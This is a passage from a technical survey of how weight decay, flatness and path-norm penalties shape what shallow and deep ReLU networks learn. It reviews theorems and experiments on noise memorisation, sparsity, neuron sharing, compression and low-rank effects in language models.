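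Even with one input, including the ends of the interval slows the guaranteed rate from $N^{-4/5}$ to $N^{-4/11}$, and no estimator can do better than order $N^{-1/2}$ over the whole class.

The lower bound concerns a class of functions, so it doesn't prove that gradient descent performs badly when the target is simple. That would happen only if gradient descent reached the flat solutions that memorise noise, as it did in the simulations of Liang, Qiao and colleagues.

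### Data that are easy or hard to memorise

The extreme case is data on the surface of a sphere. There, a hyperplane can separate any training input from all the others, so each example can have its own neuron. Set the neuron's output weight to $\pm1$, and scale its input weights and bias so that its value at $x_i$ is $|y_i|$. The network then fits every label exactly. Apart from the output bias, the gradients at different examples involve different neurons, and each contributes only $(y_i^2 + 2)/N$ to the curvature. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, conclude that

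$$\lambda_{\max} \le 1 + \frac{D^2 + 2}{N}$$

if all labels have size at most $D$. For 1,000 examples with labels $\pm1$, the largest eigenvalue is at most 1.003, so the minimum is stable for every step size up to 1.99. No minimum at all is stable above 2, because the output bias alone makes the largest eigenvalue at least 1. Flatness thus provides no protection here, even against random labels. The input weights do not appear in the bound, so they can be as large as the separation requires.

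A continuous range of cases lies between the sphere and the ball. If the fraction of data within distance $\varepsilon$ of the sphere is $\varepsilon^\alpha$, the lower bound on the worst gap between training error and expected error is of order $N^{-2\alpha/(d - 1 + 2\alpha)}$. For $d = 10$, the exponent is 0.02 when $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.53 when $\alpha = 5$. Concentrating the data near the centre makes memorisation harder, because the outer caps contain fewer examples.

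Liang, Cloninger and colleagues also prove that if the data lie on a mixture of $m$-dimensional balls inside $\mathbb{R}^d$, the gap for flat solutions is at most of order $N^{-1/(2m+4)}$, up to logarithms and a constant that may depend on $d$. For data on lines, the rate in this bound is $N^{-1/6}$ for every $d$. The bound improves for low-dimensional data because, on each ball, a neuron's output varies only through the part of its weight vector parallel to that ball. When the data lie on a few lines, for example, a fold meets each line in at most one point, so there are far fewer ways to isolate individual examples than in a full ball.

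The proof splits the input space by half-space depth, the smallest fraction of the data on one side of any hyperplane through a point. A neuron whose fold passes through a deep region must be active on many examples, so $g$ has a positive lower bound and the ordinary path-norm theory applies. In the shallow region, the proof uses a worst-case bound and relies on the region containing little data. The overall bound is therefore useful only if much of the data is deep, which rules out data on a sphere, where every point has depth zero.

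### Flatness and the logistic loss

All these results use squared error, whose second derivative with respect to the prediction is constant. The logistic loss becomes flat as predictions become confident, and this removes the protection even with one input. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, take $N$ evenly spaced inputs with arbitrary labels $\pm1$ and construct a network with $f(x_i) = \gamma y_i$. Its largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most of order

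$$(N^2\gamma + 1)\,e^{-\gamma}.$$

For $N = 100$ and $\gamma = 30$, this is about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. The network fits every noisy label with high confidence, yet its minimum is flat enough for gradient descent to be stable there at any practical step size.

Flatness still limits the function where its predictions are uncertain, with probabilities not close to 0 or 1. Qiao and Wang obtain nearly optimal rates between the leftmost and rightmost uncertain regions if the network already generalises to some extent. They also prove a bound that depends on the size of the learned parameters. Weight decay controls that size and excludes the overconfident solutions that flatness allows.

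## Experiments with trained networks

The experiments below, mostly with small networks, test whether gradient descent ends at a flat minimum that memorises noise, at one of the sparse networks that the representer theorem describes, or at neither.

### Noisy labels in several dimensions

Liang and colleagues tested their theorem on flat minima with a linear target. They drew inputs uniformly from the unit ball and set each label to $w^\top x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where $\|w\| = 1$. Their shallow networks had four times as many neurons as examples. For every dimension from 1 to 5 and sample sizes from 32 to 512, they trained five networks and took the median error.

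Without weight decay, at a step size of 0.2, the error fell more slowly with $N$ as the dimension grew. The slope on a log-log plot was about 0.1 at $d = 5$. With weight decay of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, the slopes stayed above 0.5. Over this sixteenfold range of sample sizes, a slope of 0.1 means the error falls by 24%, and a slope of 0.5 means it falls by 75%. At $d = 5$, the upper bound for stable minima has an exponent of 0.096, so the measured rate is close to the slowest rate consistent with the bound, even though the target is linear.

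Another experiment used 2,048 neurons and 512 training examples in 10 dimensions. With a step size of $\eta = 0.9$ and no weight decay, the largest Hessian eigenvalue oscillated around $2/\eta \approx 2.2$, the edge of stability. Each neuron was active on at most a tenth of the examples but kept large weights, like the neurons in the proof of the lower bound. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.1, all neurons remained active and their weights stayed small.

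Liang and colleagues report training errors of 1.105 without weight decay and 0.055 with it. These values make sense only as errors against the true function, measured at the training inputs. The average squared noise in the labels is about 1, so the true function has a squared error of about 1 against the labels, and a network that fits the labels exactly has the same error against the true function. If 1.105 were the error against the labels, the first network would be underfitting, whereas the paper describes it as overfitting. An error of 0.055 against the labels would mean that the regularised network had memorised nearly all the noise. In a related experiment, Liang and colleagues report that the training loss falls with dimension while the "training MSE" rises, so the two terms must refer to different quantities.

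On this reading, always predicting zero would give an error of $\tfrac1{12} \approx 0.083$, the average of $(w^\top x)^2$ for uniform inputs in the 10-dimensional ball. Ordinary least squares would have an expected error of $11/512 \approx 0.021$. The network without weight decay has 13 times the error of predicting zero. The network with weight decay has an error only a third lower than predicting zero, which suggests that the penalty was strong enough to remove much of the signal along with the noise.

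The step size and the weight decay change together, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of weight decay. According to the stability theory, a smaller step size permits sharper minima, so it should not help by itself. But smaller steps also slow training, so the network may not have had time to fit the noise.

Further runs in five dimensions varied the step size alone, holding the product of step size and training time fixed. With larger steps, more neurons were active on only a few examples. In another set of runs, with noise variance 0.25, the slope at $d = 5$ was almost zero, and large steps gave worse results than small ones. Part of the gap between 1.105 and 0.055 may therefore come from the step size. The experiments still show that gradient descent can reach flat minima that memorise noise.

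### Training towards the sparsest fit

For one-dimensional data, the theory gives the exact answer that training should reach. Nakhleh and Nowak used the six points $(-2,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(3,0)$, for which the only sparsest fit is

$$\rho(x+1) - 2\rho(x - \tfrac12) + \rho(x-2).$$

The connect-the-dots function needs four neurons, each with a slope change of size 1. This function and the sparsest fit both have a total slope change of 4, so weight decay penalises them equally. With $p = 0.4$, the penalty $\sum_k|v_kw_k|^p$ is 3.32 for the sparsest fit and 4 for connect-the-dots. By the paper's theorem, the sparsest fit is the unique minimiser on these data for every $p$ between 0 and 1.

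Their algorithm replaces the power with a weighted sum of absolute values and updates the coefficients at every step. A neuron of current size $|v_kw_k|$ gets a coefficient proportional to $|v_kw_k|^{p-1}$. For $p = 0.4$, a neuron of size 0.01 has a coefficient 16 times as large as a neuron of size 1, which pushes small neurons to zero.

The experiments trained networks of 80 neurons for 100,000 epochs. With $p = 0.4$, training recovered the three-neuron solution. With $p = 0.7$ and $p = 1$, one small extra neuron remained near $x = \tfrac12$. For $p = 1$ this is consistent with the theory, since solutions with extra neurons can also be minimisers. For $p = 0.7$ it means training had not reached the global minimum.

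All three penalties gave far sparser networks than AdamW, but this is weak evidence about weight decay. AdamW applies decoupled weight decay, which in general does not minimise the path norm. The run was also too short for AdamW to remove neurons. At a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.003, the product $|v_kw_k|$ of a neuron that no longer affects the loss shrinks only from 1 to about 0.0025 over the whole run.

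The second data set had 10 random points in 50 dimensions with random labels, and the networks had 100 neurons. For all three values of $p$, at most 20 of the trained network's 5,100 input weights and biases were nonzero, which agrees with the theoretical bound of $2N$ for the sparsest fit. However, these data don't need a nonlinear fit, because an affine function with 10 nonzero coefficients passes through 10 generic points in 50 dimensions, and two neurons can represent it. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm finds sparse weights, but not that it finds the sparsest solution to a problem that needs nonlinearity.

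### Path norm in place of weight decay

With one input and $p = 1$, this algorithm coincides with an earlier one from *PathProx*, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed to exploit the equivalence between weight decay and the path norm. Each iteration of their method takes an ordinary gradient step and rescales each neuron's input weights to length 1. It then shortens the neuron's vector of output weights by $\eta\lambda$, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than that. In deep networks, the method groups the layers in pairs, so that each weight belongs to only one pair.

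To test the equivalence, Yang and colleagues trained a fully connected network on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. Ordinary gradient descent lowered the weight decay objective at about the same rate whether they wrote the penalty as the sum of squares or as the path norm. Their proximal method (the shortening step) lowered it faster, so the improvement came from how the algorithm handles the penalty rather than from the penalty's formula.

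Further experiments compared accuracy on larger problems, including the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs and the SVHN dataset of house numbers. The image network VGG19 has 16 convolutional layers, in which each unit is a channel rather than a single neuron.

| Data and network | Accuracy, weight decay | Accuracy, PathProx | Active units, PathProx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MNIST digits, fully connected | 90.87% | 91.46% | 99.9% |
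| Full MNIST, fully connected | 98.29% | 98.21% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 90.41% | 90.79% | 48.3% |
| SVHN, VGG19 | 94.68% | 95.51% | 44.0% |

With weight decay, every unit stayed active. Accuracy differed by at most 0.8 percentage points. Yang and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ separately for each method, so the final networks need not minimise the same objective. Removing half the units of VGG19 left its accuracy unchanged or slightly higher. On images with artificial corruptions such as blur and fog, PathProx was clearly better in only one of three comparisons.

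Weight decay leaves every unit active even though the two penalties have the same minimisers, and a simple calculation suggests that this is because it is slow. For a unit that no longer affects the loss, with input and output weights of length 1 and $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$, PathProx shortens the output weights by 0.0001 per step, so they reach zero after 10,000 steps. Weight decay multiplies both sets of weights by 0.9999 per step, so the product of their lengths never reaches zero and takes about 58,000 steps to fall below $10^{-5}$.

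In a further experiment on MNIST, Yang and colleagues used that value as the threshold, training for up to 30,000 steps and then removing the units below it. Weight decay never produced a network with fewer than 64% of its units active, whereas PathProx found much sparser ones. But of the eight combinations of learning rate and $\lambda$ they tried, only the one with the largest values of both would have allowed weight decay to shrink such a unit below the threshold in time. The architectures also differed, because PathProx ran on a version of the network with each weight matrix split into two factors. The result shows that weight decay is a slow way to find sparse networks, but is compatible with the minimisers of the weight-decay objective being sparse.

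### Several outputs

A much longer run supports this explanation. In *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, Shenouda and colleagues prove that weight decay encourages different outputs to share neurons. If two neurons with nearly the same input weights feed different outputs, merging them lowers the objective. For example, separate neurons with output weights 3 and 4 have a total penalty of 7, while the penalty for a single shared neuron is the length of its output vector, $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$.

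Their test used 50 points in the plane, each with three labels generated by a random network of five neurons. They trained networks of 150 neurons on these data for two million iterations. With weight decay, five neurons remained active, and all three outputs used them. With a penalty on the absolute values of the individual weights, 85 remained active, and with no penalty, 130 did. They set each penalty's coefficient as large as possible while the network still fitted the data.

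The experiment used Adam with a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay coefficient of $10^{-6}$. At these settings, decoupled weight decay, as in AdamW, would have shrunk each weight by only 0.4% over the run, so the penalty was presumably part of the loss. Adam then also rescales the penalty's gradient, which can remove an idle neuron much faster than decoupled decay would. The experiment is therefore closer to the theory than one with AdamW.

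Five neurons are far fewer than the 150 that the representer theorem allows for 50 examples and three outputs. This result depends on the labels, though, which came from a network with five neurons. Nakhleh and colleagues proved that, with one input and generic labels for two or more outputs, the unique minimiser joins neighbouring data points with straight lines. For 50 examples, it has a kink at each of the 48 interior points, and all the outputs can share the neurons that produce these kinks. A network that shares neurons between tasks can therefore still have many of them.

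Nakhleh and colleagues also report experimental evidence for their approximate kernel theory of networks with several inputs and many tasks.

### Removing neurons after training

The general theorem allows $N^2$ neurons per layer in a deep network. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this is 2.5 billion, far more than any layer in these experiments has. Shenouda and colleagues derive a more useful bound from the trained network. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix of a layer's neuron outputs on the training set and $\Psi$ the matrix of values that the layer passes on. They prove that an equally good layer exists with at most $\operatorname{rank}(\Phi)\operatorname{rank}(\Psi)$ neurons.

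To find such a layer, they keep the neurons' input weights fixed and choose new output weight vectors $v_k$ by solving

$$\min_V \sum_k \|v_k\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad V\Phi = \Psi,$$

where the $v_k$ are the columns of $V$. This problem is convex, and a neuron whose $v_k$ is zero can go. On randomly generated matrices, the number of remaining neurons varied widely with the data but never reached the upper bound, so Shenouda and colleagues suspect that the bound could be sharper.

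They then compressed two networks, trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, by solving a version of the problem that allows a small error in $V\Phi = \Psi$. They estimated the ranks by ignoring singular values below 0.001.

| Fully connected layer | Original neurons | Approximate ranks of $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ | Product of ranks | Neurons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, last | 512 | 10, 10 | 100 | 99 |
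| AlexNet, last | 4,096 | 56, 10 | 560 | 555 |
| AlexNet, second | 4,096 | 69, 56 | 3,864 | 2,369 |
| AlexNet, first | 9,216 | 225, 69 | 15,525 | 8,208 |

Test accuracy fell only from 93.91% to 93.90% for VGG-19 and from 72.17% to 72.13% for AlexNet with all three layers compressed. The bound is informative for the last layers, where the network has only ten outputs. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, the bound is larger than the original width, so the theorem does not guarantee any compression there.

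The AlexNet results also show that ordinary training had not reached a minimum. Compression reduced the sum of squared weights by 16%, from 1,141.5 to 956.5, and slightly reduced the training loss, from 0.2203 to 0.2152. Because both the penalty and the loss fell, the compressed network has a lower objective for every value of $\lambda$. Shenouda and colleagues describe the discrepancies as minor and attribute them to the small error they allowed, but that error cannot fully explain the improvement. For VGG-19 the sum fell by only 0.2%, so that network was at least close to optimal in its last layer.

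### Tests on language models

Language models have many more layers than the networks above, and the theorems do not describe all of those layers. The closest match is attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in a text. Attention uses products of two weight matrices with no activation function between them. By the matrix factorisation result for deep networks, weight decay on the two matrices acts as a penalty on the sum of their product's singular values. It therefore favours products of low rank, whereas in shallow networks it favours having few neurons.

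Several recent measurements agree with this prediction. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that weight decay lowers the approximate rank of the attention products in Llama-2 models and in OLMo-2 models with about a billion parameters. Longer training did not have this effect. These controlled comparisons test the mechanism behind the theorem, but only for linear products, so they do not show whether weight decay reduces the number of neurons.

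For a single weight matrix, weight decay penalises the sum of squared singular values, which does not favour low rank. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) replaces this penalty with the sum of the singular values. In LLaMA models with 124 to 500 million parameters, this gave better low-rank compression than standard weight decay at the same validation loss. The result supports the distinction between penalising squares and penalising absolute values, and suggests that standard weight decay leaves some matrices in a transformer less compressible than they could be.

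*Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) measured the stable rank of weight matrices, which is $\|W\|_F^2$ divided by the square of the largest singular value. It was far below the matrix dimension in several pretrained models with up to 6 billion parameters, but the cause is unclear without versions of these models trained at different levels of weight decay. The paper did vary weight decay in a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, and stronger weight decay gave lower stable ranks.

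*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that stronger weight decay left more individual weights below fixed thresholds, such as 0.001, in models with 1.2 billion parameters. But shrinking all the weights by the same factor would also increase this count without removing any neurons.

Normalisation layers are a more serious obstacle to applying the theory. They rescale their inputs to a standard size, so multiplying the weights just before such a layer by a constant leaves the output nearly unchanged. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) points out that weight decay can then keep shrinking these weights without changing the function comparably. If the output were exactly unchanged, the weights' contribution to the penalty could be made arbitrarily small, so the representation cost of that part of the network would be zero for every function. In transformers with five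 different normalisation schemes, stronger weight decay led to more frequent spikes in the training loss. Weight decay on these weights therefore affects training, but it does not impose the norm used in the representer theorems.
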